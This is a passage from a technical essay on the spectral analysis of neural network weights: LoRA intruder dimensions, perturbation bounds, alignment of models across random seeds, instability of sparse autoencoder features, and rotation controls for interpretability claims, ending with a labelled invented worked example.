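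The critical strength depends on the upper end of the spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that it stays above zero in large matrices if the density of singular values falls gradually to zero at that end, as it does in a random matrix. If the values are evenly spaced up to the largest, the critical strength tends to zero as the matrix grows.

The formula for the critical strength has no fitted parameters, but it does require choosing how far above σ_1 to put z_0, because φ becomes infinite at σ_1 itself in any actual matrix. When Xie and Alanwar moved z_0 from 0.01% to 3% above σ_1, the critical strength typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their seven base models.

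### Tests on trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 LoRA adapters (updates BA) of rank 16 or 256. The base models included Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and models with other architectures. They predicted that an intruder would appear when they multiplied the update by s_c/‖E‖. They tested this by scaling each matrix's update by 25 factors spanning two orders of magnitude, and recorded the first factor at which the top ten vectors included an intruder, using a threshold of 0.5. This gave 9,840 scans, each covering one matrix in one adapter.

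The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82.2% of layers, averaged over adapters. Simple baselines put this figure in perspective:

| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical strength | 82% | 0.66 |
| σ_1 in place of the critical strength | 71% | 0.72 |
| The adapter's own median measured value | 83% | None |

The median does as well as the formula, but it requires running the scans first. The σ_1 rule predicts absolute strength less accurately but ranks the layers slightly better. The formula's main advantage over the median is that it needs only the pretrained spectrum and the size of the update, and can distinguish between layers. Given one layer with an intruder at the trained strength and one without, it identified the layer with the intruder 89% of the time, averaged over the 14 adapters that had both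 kinds of layer.

A modified formula did much better. Isolated large singular values can make the standard formula overestimate the critical strength, so Xie and Alanwar also evaluated it just above the rest of the spectrum. The geometric mean of the two estimates was within a factor of two for 98% of layers. They chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, but it then reached 99.7% on six adapters trained by other people.

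The standard formula typically overestimated the strength at which intruders appeared by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Most of this error disappeared when Xie and Alanwar replaced the assumption of random directions with the measured alignment between the update and the weights, and allowed any of the update's r directions to produce the first intruder.

One experiment tested which features of an update matter by applying artificial updates with equal Frobenius norms to about 24 matrices in Qwen. An update concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Updates aligned with the leading singular vectors never produced intruders. An update aligned with the bulk produced a new leading singular value at about the same strength as the random one. Its vector was never an intruder, because it was an old bulk direction that now had the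 largest singular value.

A large new singular value is therefore not enough to show that a direction is new. There is some evidence that trained updates strengthen weak existing connections. For a query matrix in GPT-3, *LoRA* measured how strongly the pretrained weights W already linked the input and output directions of a rank-4 update. The Frobenius norm of W projected onto these directions was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the leading directions of W. The update's own norm was 6.91, about 20 times the strength of the existing link.

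The theory also helps explain why full fine-tuning seldom produces intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 400 directions. The strongest part of the update that could have created a new leading vector typically reached 0.5% to 0.8% of the critical strength. LoRA concentrates its update in at most r directions, so it exceeds the critical strength much more easily.

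The link to forgetting is less settled. Xie and Alanwar amplified the rank-256 Mistral adapter only in layers they predicted to be above the critical strength. Perplexity rose to 9,340, compared with 39 when they put the same total Frobenius norm into the other layers. In Qwen and Llama, however, amplifying the layers predicted to be above the threshold caused only about 1.5 times as much damage as amplifying the others. Capping the update strength of each Mistral layer during training reduced forgetting by 62%, but a uniform cut in strength worked about as well, and halving the learning rate reduced forgetting even more. Overall update strength may matter more than which layers cross the threshold.

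The critical strengths are reproducible across random seeds. Xie and Alanwar retrained the rank-256 Mistral and Qwen adapters with two more seeds each. A layer's critical strength typically varied by about one step of the scan, or 20%, and the layer rankings had correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 between seeds. Shuttleworth and colleagues likewise found that RoBERTa had nearly the same number of intruders across five seeds. Neither check compares the intruders' directions, so intruders in the same layer could point in different directions from one seed to another.

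### Why Wedin's bound was vacuous

Xie and Alanwar also planned to use Wedin's theorem to bound how far LoRA rotates the subspace spanned by the top K singular vectors. For the bound to be informative, ‖E‖ had to be less than half the gap after the Kth singular value. They decided in advance that at least 30% of layers should meet this condition at the trained strength, but none of the 9,840 scans met it.

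The critical strength is much larger than the gap. It depends on the whole spectrum and is often a sizeable fraction of σ_1, while the gap is the distance between two neighbours among thousands of singular values. In the random 4096×4096 matrix above, the critical strength is 1 and the gap after the 16th singular value is about 0.0018. To meet the condition, an update would have to be about 1,100 times weaker than the critical strength. Trained adapters are far stronger than that. Across ranks, the strengths of the Mistral adapters were 0.72 to 1.14 times the median critical strength.

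In layers with intruders, no bound on the largest principal angle could have been informative. A new vector that enters the top K replaces an old one, so the largest angle is close to 90 degrees. The same happens when two old vectors swap places across the cutoff.

But the condition also failed in layers without intruders, including every layer of the rank-256 OLMo-2 adapter. The gaps in those layers were too narrow for the condition to hold, so its failure doesn't show that the subspaces rotated. In the random matrix, an update at 0.5% of the critical strength, which is typical of full fine-tuning in Qwen, would be nearly three times the gap after the 16th singular value. Wedin's bound would be vacuous for that update too, although full fine-tuning usually leaves the leading singular vectors easy to recognize.

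## Comparing directions across random seeds

A random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. If a direction appears in only one run, it may be an accident of that run's seed. This is fairly simple to test with two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model because, unlike two models pretrained from different seeds, they share coordinates.

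### Networks without common coordinates

Reordering the hidden units of an MLP doesn't change the function it computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. If P is the permutation matrix for the reordering, the input matrix W_in becomes PW_in and the output matrix W_out becomes W_outPᵀ. The singular values stay the same, but each left singular vector u_i of W_in becomes Pu_i, which is usually almost perpendicular to u_i in a wide layer.

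Comparing subspaces helps with near-degenerate vectors, but it doesn't help here. After a random shuffle of the units in a 4,096-unit layer, the subspace spanned by the top 50 left singular vectors has a mean overlap with the original of about 50/4,096, or 1.2%, the same as between two random subspaces.

The residual stream has even more freedom, since one can rotate it and adjust the surrounding matrices to compensate. In models such as Llama, this leaves the output exactly unchanged once one merges the learned scale factors of the normalization into the matrices that follow, because the normalization then only rescales the stream to a fixed length.

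Nothing makes two pretraining runs settle on the same coordinates, so E = W_B − W_A is not a small perturbation. If the models are unrelated, W_Bv_1 is nearly perpendicular to W_Av_1 = σ_1u_1, so ‖Ev_1‖, and therefore ‖E‖, is at least about σ_1. No gap in the spectrum of W_A can exceed σ_1, so the bound 2‖E‖/gap is at least about 2 for every singular vector and subspace. Wedin's theorem therefore gives no information until the models are aligned.

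The cosine between two models' weights, each treated as one long list of numbers, helps show whether the models share coordinates. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* found cosines of at least 0.99 between seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and of 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist models with much more extra training. However, one fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. It had been fine-tuned from a separately published checkpoint, with which it had a cosine of 0.995. The difference between the fine-tuned model and the unrelated main release had a spectrum much like that of a real fine-tuning update, so the singular values alone would not have shown that the base model was wrong.

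### Alignment by permutation

Weight matching is a search for the permutations of hidden units that bring two networks' weights as close together as possible. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, applied it to small image classifiers trained from different seeds. The singular values of the hidden layers were almost identical across ten seeds, but singular vectors from different seeds were nearly perpendicular before matching.

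Matching reduced the distance between the weights by about 7% in two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet20, and by 18 to 20% in two MLPs. If the weights were uncorrelated and equal in norm before matching, these reductions correspond to cosines of about 0.13 for the convolutional networks and 0.33 to 0.37 for the MLPs. The remaining difference is far too large for Wedin's theorem to give a useful bound.

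Even so, averaging the weights of two matched networks gave a network that worked nearly as well as the originals. Ito and colleagues explain this by the alignment of the leading singular vectors, which they measure with the score

R = (1/n) Σ_{i,j} (u_iᵀu′_j)(v_iᵀv′_j)

Here n is the number of singular pairs kept from each network, and the primes mark the second network's vectors after matching. R was close to zero without matching. With matching, it was higher for pairs whose singular values exceeded 30% of the largest than for all pairs, although it reached only about 0.2 in VGG11 and ResNet20. The matching method partly explains why R was higher for the leading pairs, because minimizing the distance amounts to maximizing the same sum with each term weighted by σ_iσ′_j.

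R doesn't show whether individual singular vectors match, because it sums over all i and j and so stays the same under a common rotation of the second network's kept pairs. R also depends on whether the two networks link input and output directions in the same way, so it can be near zero even when they have the same left subspace and the same right subspace.

The result also depends on how one chooses the permutation. Ito and colleagues also tried searching directly for permutations that give the averaged network a low loss. The averaged VGG11 again worked well, with a loss only 0.06 above the mean of the two originals. But R was 0.036, so this method did not bring the networks' singular vectors noticeably closer, as weight matching had.

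### Alignment by rotation

To align two residual streams, one can run both models on the same n inputs, store the activations as the rows of two n×d matrices, A and B, and find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes ‖A − BQ‖_F. If BᵀA has the SVD XΣYᵀ, the solution is Q = XYᵀ. A direction u in the second model corresponds to Qᵀu in the first.

A rotation has enough free parameters to make unrelated models appear to agree. Suppose A and B contain independent Gaussian numbers and d = 768. The best rotation Q gives A and BQ an overall cosine of about 0.98 with 50 inputs, but only about 0.07 with 100,000. It is fairer to test Q on activations from inputs that were not used to choose it.

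Fitting the alignment to the singular vectors themselves would be even worse, because unrelated directions could then appear to match. A rotation can map any k-dimensional subspace exactly onto any other. A permutation can make two unrelated vectors with Gaussian entries almost identical by rearranging one to match the order of the other's entries by size. The directions being compared should therefore have no special role in choosing the alignment.

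In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few extremely large activations caused 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten language models to lie along a single direction. A rotation that aligned this direction and little else could still have a small average error.

### Comparison through a shared vocabulary

Two models with the same tokenizer share a list of tokens, so one can compare some of their directions without fitting anything. If u is a direction in the residual stream and W_U is the unembedding matrix, W_U u gives a score for every token. Rotating the stream by Q changes u to Qu and W_U to W_U Qᵀ. This leaves the scores unchanged, so one can compare them directly between the two models.

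This measures only a direction's immediate effect on the token scores. A direction that mainly passes information to later layers may have little immediate effect, and two directions that differ inside the network may favour similar tokens.

One could instead use the token embeddings to fit a rotation between seeds, but the embeddings may differ by more than a rotation. *Context Staircase* (2026) trained small networks on addition and modular addition, and changing only the seed visibly changed the pattern of cosines between token embeddings. Rotations preserve cosines, so no rotation could have aligned these embeddings exactly. Larger language models may vary less, since their embeddings have to reflect much richer data.

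### Multi-seed suites and universal subspaces

The models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) may be the most suitable public models for comparing pretraining seeds. They were trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy and learning phases were mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

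Van der Wal and colleagues used angles between subspaces to compare linear classifiers trained on successive checkpoints of one run, which does not test whether directions recur across seeds. They also compared summary statistics of the weights across seeds, including the variance of the singular values, but not the singular vectors.

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional weight subspaces, largely regardless of initialization or training data. They stack the corresponding matrices of many models, subtract a mean, and use the SVD to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variance. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 fine-tuned versions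 of LLaMA3-8B.

Much of this evidence doesn't test independence from the pretraining seed, because the Mistral adapters share one base model and the LLaMA versions share another. For full weights, each matrix is W_0 + E_m, where W_0 is the common pretrained matrix and E_m is one model's update. The method subtracts an average for each feature, not W_0, so the shared directions can largely be those of W_0. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that several measures of weight similarity gave scores close to 1 for models with a common base, because of the structure they inherited from it.

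Kaushik and colleagues provide a better test with networks they describe as trained from scratch. When they projected nine such ResNet-50 image classifiers onto a shared subspace, mean accuracy fell only from 81.00% to 77.91%. They also reconstructed 20 image generators, each from a subspace estimated from the other 19, with comparable image quality.

This is surprising if each network orders its hidden units arbitrarily. The method takes "aligned" weight matrices as input but has no step that aligns them. Some coordinates of a convolutional network, such as the positions within a filter, mean the same thing in every network. A shared subspace can also be large enough to contain most of each network's directions. A useful control would be to shuffle each network's hidden units separately before extracting the subspace. If the accuracy stayed the same, the result would not depend on the networks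 having learned the same directions in a common set of hidden units.

Kaushik and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to bound the error in estimating a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. The bound assumes a spectral gap, and they say it does not prove universality. The bound also applies to the functions that networks compute, which they connect to the weights only in an idealized case where all the models start from the same pretrained weights.

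None of these three studies of independently trained networks tests whether individual singular vectors differ more between seeds than the subspaces they span, so the studies don't show how much of the disagreement between pretraining seeds comes from near-degeneracy.

### Fine-tuning one model twice

Two fine-tuned versions of the same model can be compared without aligning them first. The earlier seed checks on LoRA intruders compared their number and critical strength, but *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* compares directions. It reports full fine-tuning of two small language models on instructions, encyclopedia articles or Python code. The table gives the mean subspace overlap between the top 16 left singular vectors of pairs of updates, averaged over matrices.

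| Pair of updates | SmolLM2-360M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Encyclopedia articles, two seeds | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Python code, two seeds | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Two different datasets | 0.12–0.13 | 0.20–0.22 |
| Random subspaces | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Updates from the same kind of data agree far more than they would by chance, and the effect of the dataset is much clearer in SmolLM2 than in Qwen. The rows for two seeds don't isolate the effect of the seed, because each second run also drew a new sample of data. In Qwen, the two instruction runs shared 19% of their examples, the two code runs 6% and the two encyclopedia runs 1%.

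Another comparison suggests that the new samples account for some of the disagreement. A longer code run included 97% of the original run's examples, and its update overlapped with the original update by 0.54 in SmolLM2 and 0.37 in Qwen. Both overlaps are higher than those between the two code seeds, even though the longer run trained on about two and a half times as much code.

An overlap of 0.51 could mean that about half of the 16 directions recur exactly and the rest are unrelated, or that all 16 principal angles are about 44 degrees. Directions that ranked in the top 16 in one seed but not in another would also have lowered the overlap. The paper doesn't compare individual vectors, so it doesn't test whether the top 16 vectors are less stable than the subspace they span.

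They also describe the updates, not the fine-tuned matrices. When both updates are small, the two fine-tuned matrices can have very similar leading singular subspaces just because both matrices are close to the same pretrained matrix.

Overlap between singular subspaces can also miss functional differences, because a matrix E and its negative −E have the same singular subspaces. The paper trained Qwen with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then ran a control with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The subspace overlap of the first DPO update was 0.27 with the control update and 0.28 with the update from a second DPO run. The signed cosine between whole updates separated the two better. It was 0.040 with the control and 0.084 with the second run, even though the control used all the same pairs as the first run and the second run shared only 16% of them.

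In SmolLM2, updates from different datasets had signed cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004, although their subspaces overlapped several times more than random subspaces. The updates wrote to some of the same output directions without making the same change to the matrix.

### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

The most extensive seed comparison concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to find interpretable directions in a model's activations. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few features with positive weights. The features need not be perpendicular, and there are usually many more of them than dimensions in the activation space.

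In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and used at most 64 features for any activation. All the SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. The activations all came from one copy of GPT-2, so the SAEs also shared a coordinate system.

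Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity with any feature there was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Requiring one-to-one matches gave almost the same result.

The unstable features still occupied similar subspaces from one seed to the next. The leading singular vectors of one SAE's set of unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as of its own. A linear classifier trained to identify one SAE's unstable features worked about as well on another SAE.

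These subspaces are not very low-dimensional. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values scaled to sum to 1, so k equal singular values have effective rank k. The unstable features had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 times the full dimension, or about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. For equally large sets of stable features, the ratio was 0.80 to 0.81.

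A random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture 59% of a direction's squared length on average, so high agreement at that size is weak evidence of shared structure. The effective rank should also be compared with a random baseline, which is about 0.81 of the maximum for 768 random directions in 768 dimensions and higher for more directions. The unstable features are clearly more concentrated than the stable ones, but their subspace has more than half of the full space's dimensions, and "low-dimensional" suggests far fewer.

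### Why unstable SAE features aren't mixed singular vectors

Individual directions that vary within a reproducible subspace look like singular vectors that have mixed within a cluster of close singular values. But the features of a sparse dictionary have no singular values, so their stability can't be determined by a gap between them. It depends on the training objective as well as the activations, whereas a matrix's singular vectors depend only on the matrix. With the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size, SAEs that penalized the total size of the feature weights had fewer than 1% unstable features, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

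Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show one way such features can arise. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds reliably recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two independent directions in a plane span it, so an SAE can approximate combinations of the 20 features in many ways.

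Unlike tied singular vectors, the 20 original features were not arbitrary, and the data contained information about them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the 80 well-identified features from the activations and clustering the remainder. They caution that the synthetic example does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by setting the weights of some features to zero. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so each test removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

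That result is for random samples of unstable features, but a few individual unstable features can matter a great deal. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much removing each one reduced the performance of GPT-2 and four other models. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 did not reappear in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Many of these important features helped reconstruct the single direction that dominated the activations.

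Such an SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their weights are. It can therefore reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. When Delisle and Tan penalized the size of these weights in SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

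The dominant direction is also the first singular vector of the mean-centered activation matrix. In GPT-2 it accounted for 97% of the variance, so the second singular value was at most 18% of the first. A gap this wide makes the singular vector very stable, yet the features that reconstructed this direction were among the least reproducible in the dictionary.

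## How to test a claim about a direction

Suppose a paper says that u_3, the third left singular vector of a weight matrix, represents dates. That sentence can contain any of four claims:

- u_3 is the third left singular vector of this matrix.
- The model uses u_3 as a unit, so the rest of the network treats it differently from neighbouring directions.
- Another model contains the same unit.
- Training changed the unit.

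A small gap between singular values has little effect on the claim about the matrix itself, because the stored weights determine u_3 up to sign unless the third singular value matches another to within rounding error.

A small gap between the singular value of u_3 and its neighbors weakens the claim that the model uses u_3 as a unit. The claim may still be true, but the SVD gives no reason to prefer u_3 to the other directions in its cluster. A wide gap doesn't establish the claim either. Climate scientists often summarize a long series of weather maps by the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. In *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) argue that single eigenvectors generally don't correspond to separate physical processes, even without sampling error. For a planet on an elliptical orbit, for example, the eigenvectors are the long and short axes of the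 ellipse, but a model of motion along the long axis alone would not explain the orbit.

If the gap between singular values is small, a low cosine between singular vectors from two models, or from two points in training, is weak evidence of a meaningful difference, because mixing within a cluster of close singular values can also produce a low cosine. A high cosine is more reliable, since a small gap can't create agreement. But two fine-tuned models may agree only because neither has moved far from the pretrained weights.

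### What can single out an axis

The case for single directions is that other parts of the network may single out an axis that this matrix leaves open.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes of coordinates before a nonlinearity can be matched by another change after it. For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the only ones are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. A general rotation can't be matched, so ReLU makes the neuron axes special. Rotating a layer's axes made fewer of them interpretable in a ResNet-50 image classifier, but not in two networks without an activation function at that point.

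This argument can apply to the left singular vectors of an MLP input matrix and the right singular vectors of an MLP output matrix, because both lie in the space of neurons. It doesn't apply to directions in the residual stream. Even in that space of neurons, it supports a singular vector only if the vector lies close to a neuron axis.

Activations can also favour an axis, and rotation can test whether they do. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied the 256 units of a late layer in AlexNet, an image classifier. They compared the image regions that activated each unit with regions people had labelled, and counted the distinct concepts the units detected. A random rotation of the 256 axes reduced the count by 80%, although the rotated layer carried the same information. Smaller rotations reduced it less.

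One can test interventions in the same way. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared deleting single units of image classifiers with deleting randomly rotated directions. Deleting single units reduced accuracy more on particular classes, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. A test of an intervention should therefore measure the behaviour that the label predicts, such as answers about dates, and not just general performance.

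### When rotated axes do just as well

Rotated axes often get equally plausible labels, which is an argument against treating a plausible label as evidence that a direction is special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the images that most activated a random direction seemed to share a theme just as clearly as those that most activated a single unit.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether random directions in a language model look as interpretable as individual neurons. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or had strongly activated some direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons and 82% of 33 random directions, but for only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. The patterns also depended on the dataset. One neuron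 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and to dated historical events in another. These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which isn't the direct output of a nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately, so there was less reason to expect their axes to be special than in AlexNet.

Automated labelling doesn't remove the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that several automated scores were nearly as high for dictionaries of frozen random directions as for learned dictionaries.

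An intervention can be ambiguous too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a small linear network in which an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The output is x, and it seems to come from the third unit. But replacing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for another input changes the output by exactly as much as replacing the third unit's value in the same way. In the original axes, this looks like an illusion because the replacement makes the second unit nonzero, although that unit is zero for every input. But in a rotated set of axes that includes (1, 1, 0)/√2, that direction carries the input to the output. Deciding which description is right requires some reason other than the intervention to prefer one set of axes.

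An unstable singular vector does not necessarily represent an unstable feature. In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, one feature hardly moved during training, while the leading left singular vector rotated to align with it around step 1,500.

### North's rule and its replacement

Climate scientists have a standard test for eigenvectors that are too close to interpret separately. They estimate a covariance matrix from a limited number of observations, so its eigenvalues have sampling errors. North and co-authors proposed comparing these errors with the spacing of the eigenvalues in 1982. Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2007), in *Empirical orthogonal functions and related techniques in atmospheric science*, give the error as

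Δλ ≈ λ√(2/n)

where λ is an eigenvalue and n is the effective number of independent observations. If n = 150, the error is about 12%. Eigenvalues of 10 and 9 then have errors of about 1.2 and 1.0, so their ranges overlap and their eigenvectors may be arbitrary mixtures. As Hannachi and colleagues point out, any linear combination of such patterns is as significant as each pattern alone.

Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advise against cutting between eigenvalues whose ranges overlap. They also derive the typical angle, in radians, by which eigenvector i turns towards eigenvector j:

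√(λ_iλ_j/n)/|λ_i − λ_j|

This is a coupling divided by a gap, as in the first-order formula for singular vectors. The angle is about 20 degrees when an eigenvector only just passes North's criterion, so passing the test doesn't make an eigenvector exact.

A weight matrix has no sampling error to put in the numerator, because its values are exact apart from rounding, not estimated from n observations. The relevant uncertainty is how the singular vectors respond to a particular change E, such as a round of fine-tuning. The numerator therefore becomes the coupling introduced earlier, |u_iᵀEv_j + u_jᵀEv_i|/2. The result depends on E, so the same two vectors can be well separated under rounding and near-degenerate under fine-tuning. North's rule does apply directly to the covariance matrix of a model's activations, because that matrix is estimated from a sample. The effective n is then usually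 smaller than the number of tokens, since tokens from the same text are correlated.

### From gaps to subspaces

For two models that share coordinates, the test starts with the difference between their weights, E = W_B − W_A. Separately trained models need to be aligned first. Counting the entries of E that are exactly zero can reveal rounding problems. In a first round of runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, storing the weights in a 16-bit format left 77 to 98% of them unchanged, so the measured update was an artefact of rounding.

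The next step is to compute the gaps and couplings. Two vectors are linked if their coupling is at least as large as their gap, and vectors joined by a chain of links form one cluster. Many weaker couplings can also add up, so the sum of the squared coupling-to-gap ratios for each vector is a useful second check. For small singular values, one should also compare E's coupling to unused directions with σ_i. If the chain runs through most of the spectrum, as it may in the bulk, there is no separate cluster, and projecting a vector onto a window of old vectors is more informative.

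An analyst should choose the cuts at wide gaps between clusters of singular values before reading any labels. Otherwise, the analyst can easily move a cut until the subspace appears as stable, or as altered, as they expected.

The next step is to compare the subspaces on each side of the matrix, using all the principal angles and the mean overlap, whose baseline for random subspaces is k/d. The difference ‖U_B − U_A‖_F can't replace these measures, because random sign flips alone make it about √(2k), even when the subspaces are identical (*No Subspace to Track*, 2026). Matrices with equal subspaces can still behave differently, so one should also compare W_Bv_i with W_Av_i for the old input directions v_i.

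Random changes of matched size show how much movement to expect from size alone. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* uses

W_A + G‖E‖_F/‖G‖_F

where G is a Gaussian matrix. This matches the Frobenius norm but usually not the spectral norm. For instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ratio ‖E‖²_F/‖E‖² was 4.5 times lower than for noise, so the real update's spectral norm was roughly twice that of the matched noise. Multiplying E by random orthogonal matrices on both sides, as described earlier, matches both norms.

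These controls only test claims about geometry. One random change of the same size as a real update reduced a model's accuracy on school math problems from 60% to 5%, so a matched perturbation doesn't give an equally capable model.

### Rotating the axes within a cluster

If a label or an effect belongs to one axis, it should weaken when the axis rotates within its cluster. Let U_C and V_C hold the cluster's k left and right singular vectors, and let R be a random k×k rotation. The rotated axes are the columns of U_C R and V_C R. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists random rotations of a representation among the easy-to-run controls for interpretability claims. Franco and colleagues rotate the whole basis, so rotating only within the cluster is a narrower test.

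For a near-tie, the rotated pairs aren't quite another SVD of the matrix, but one can still test them without changing the starting model. Take a rotated output axis q = U_Cr, where r is a random unit vector, and delete the matrix's output along q:

W → (I − qqᵀ)W

If q = u_i, this removes σ_iu_iv_iᵀ. For any other q in the cluster, the removed part has a spectral norm between the cluster's smallest and largest singular values. The interventions are therefore nearly equal in size, which makes the comparison fair.

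To test the labels, a researcher can show the annotator or labelling program the original and rotated axes in random order, without marking which is which. The test should use more than one dataset, because a label may describe the dataset instead of the direction. If the rotated axes get equally good labels, the evidence supports at most a label for the subspace.

The interventions should test whether deleting u_i has a larger effect than deleting most other axes in the cluster. A large effect alone isn't enough, because if the whole cluster matters, most of its axes will have some effect. To first order, the effect of deleting q is a quadratic function of r, so the effects of any k perpendicular axes in the cluster add up to the same total. Solving a k×k eigenvalue problem gives the axis with the largest first-order effect. If that axis is far from u_i and the result holds on new data,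 the model may have a preferred axis that the SVD didn't return.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. Testing six singular vectors with a standard correction for multiple comparisons would take 120 draws for each. The test is strict in a plane, where many random axes lie close to the original. For less than 5% of axes to have an effect at least as large as that of u_i, u_i must lie within about 4.5 degrees of the axis with the largest effect.

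### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A 64×64 matrix has six non-zero singular values, and fine-tuning changes them slightly:

| | σ_1 | σ_2 | σ_3 | σ_4 | σ_5 | σ_6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.03 | 8.00 | 7.97 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| After | 8.09 | 8.00 | 7.91 | 4.09 | 4.00 | 3.91 |

A researcher has labelled the second singular pair "dates" and the fifth "places". The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.67 for u_2 and 0.60 for u_5, so both seem to have turned by about 50 degrees. Matching new vectors to old ones by similarity doesn't help, because the new u_2 has a cosine of 0.67 with both the old u_2 and the old u_3.

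The couplings explain part of this. In the upper group, E couples the first vector to each of the other two with strength 0.06, and the gaps are 0.03 and 0.06, so all three belong to one cluster. In the lower group, the couplings range from 0.21 to 0.32 and the gaps are again at most 0.06. E doesn't couple the two groups, and the gap between them is 3.94, so the researcher cuts after the third and sixth values.

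Both norms of E are about 2.5. The simple bound 2‖E‖/gap is about 1.3 at the first cut, which allows any angle, so the researcher has to measure the subspaces:

| Measurement | Upper cluster | Lower cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines of left vectors, matched by rank | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Principal angles, left | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 0°, 37° |
| Mean overlap, left | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Mean overlap, right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
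| Expected left overlap under matched Gaussian noise | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Expected overlap of random subspaces | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two clusters have similar cosines for different reasons. The upper subspace hasn't moved, and the output for the old v_2 has changed by only 0.8%, so the low cosine for "dates" comes from a new choice of axes.

The lower cluster still has the same input subspace, but one of its output directions has tilted by 37 degrees. Matched noise would also mix the individual vectors, because its typical coupling of 0.028 is close to the gap of 0.03, but it would hardly tilt the subspace. Randomly rotated copies of E would give an average overlap of about 0.98, well above the observed 0.88. The tilted direction is (u_4 + u_5 + u_6)/√3, which is 55 degrees from the vector labelled "places". Because it includes u_5, the output for the old v_5 has changed by 37%.

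The researcher then tests the label "dates" in the original model by comparing u_2 with 20 random axes from the upper cluster. Annotators find an equally clear theme for 17 of the random axes. Deleting the output along u_2 lowers accuracy on questions about dates by 5 percentage points, but deleting it along 4 of the 20 random axes, one at a time, lowers accuracy by at least as much, which gives a p-value of 5/21, or 0.24. Deleting the output along all three axes lowers accuracy by 12 points.

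The researcher can report that the upper subspace helps the model answer questions about dates and that fine-tuning left it intact. The tests don't justify assigning "dates" to u_2 alone. In the lower cluster, fine-tuning redirected a mixture of three output directions, which altered the output for "places" without replacing the whole subspace.

### What to report

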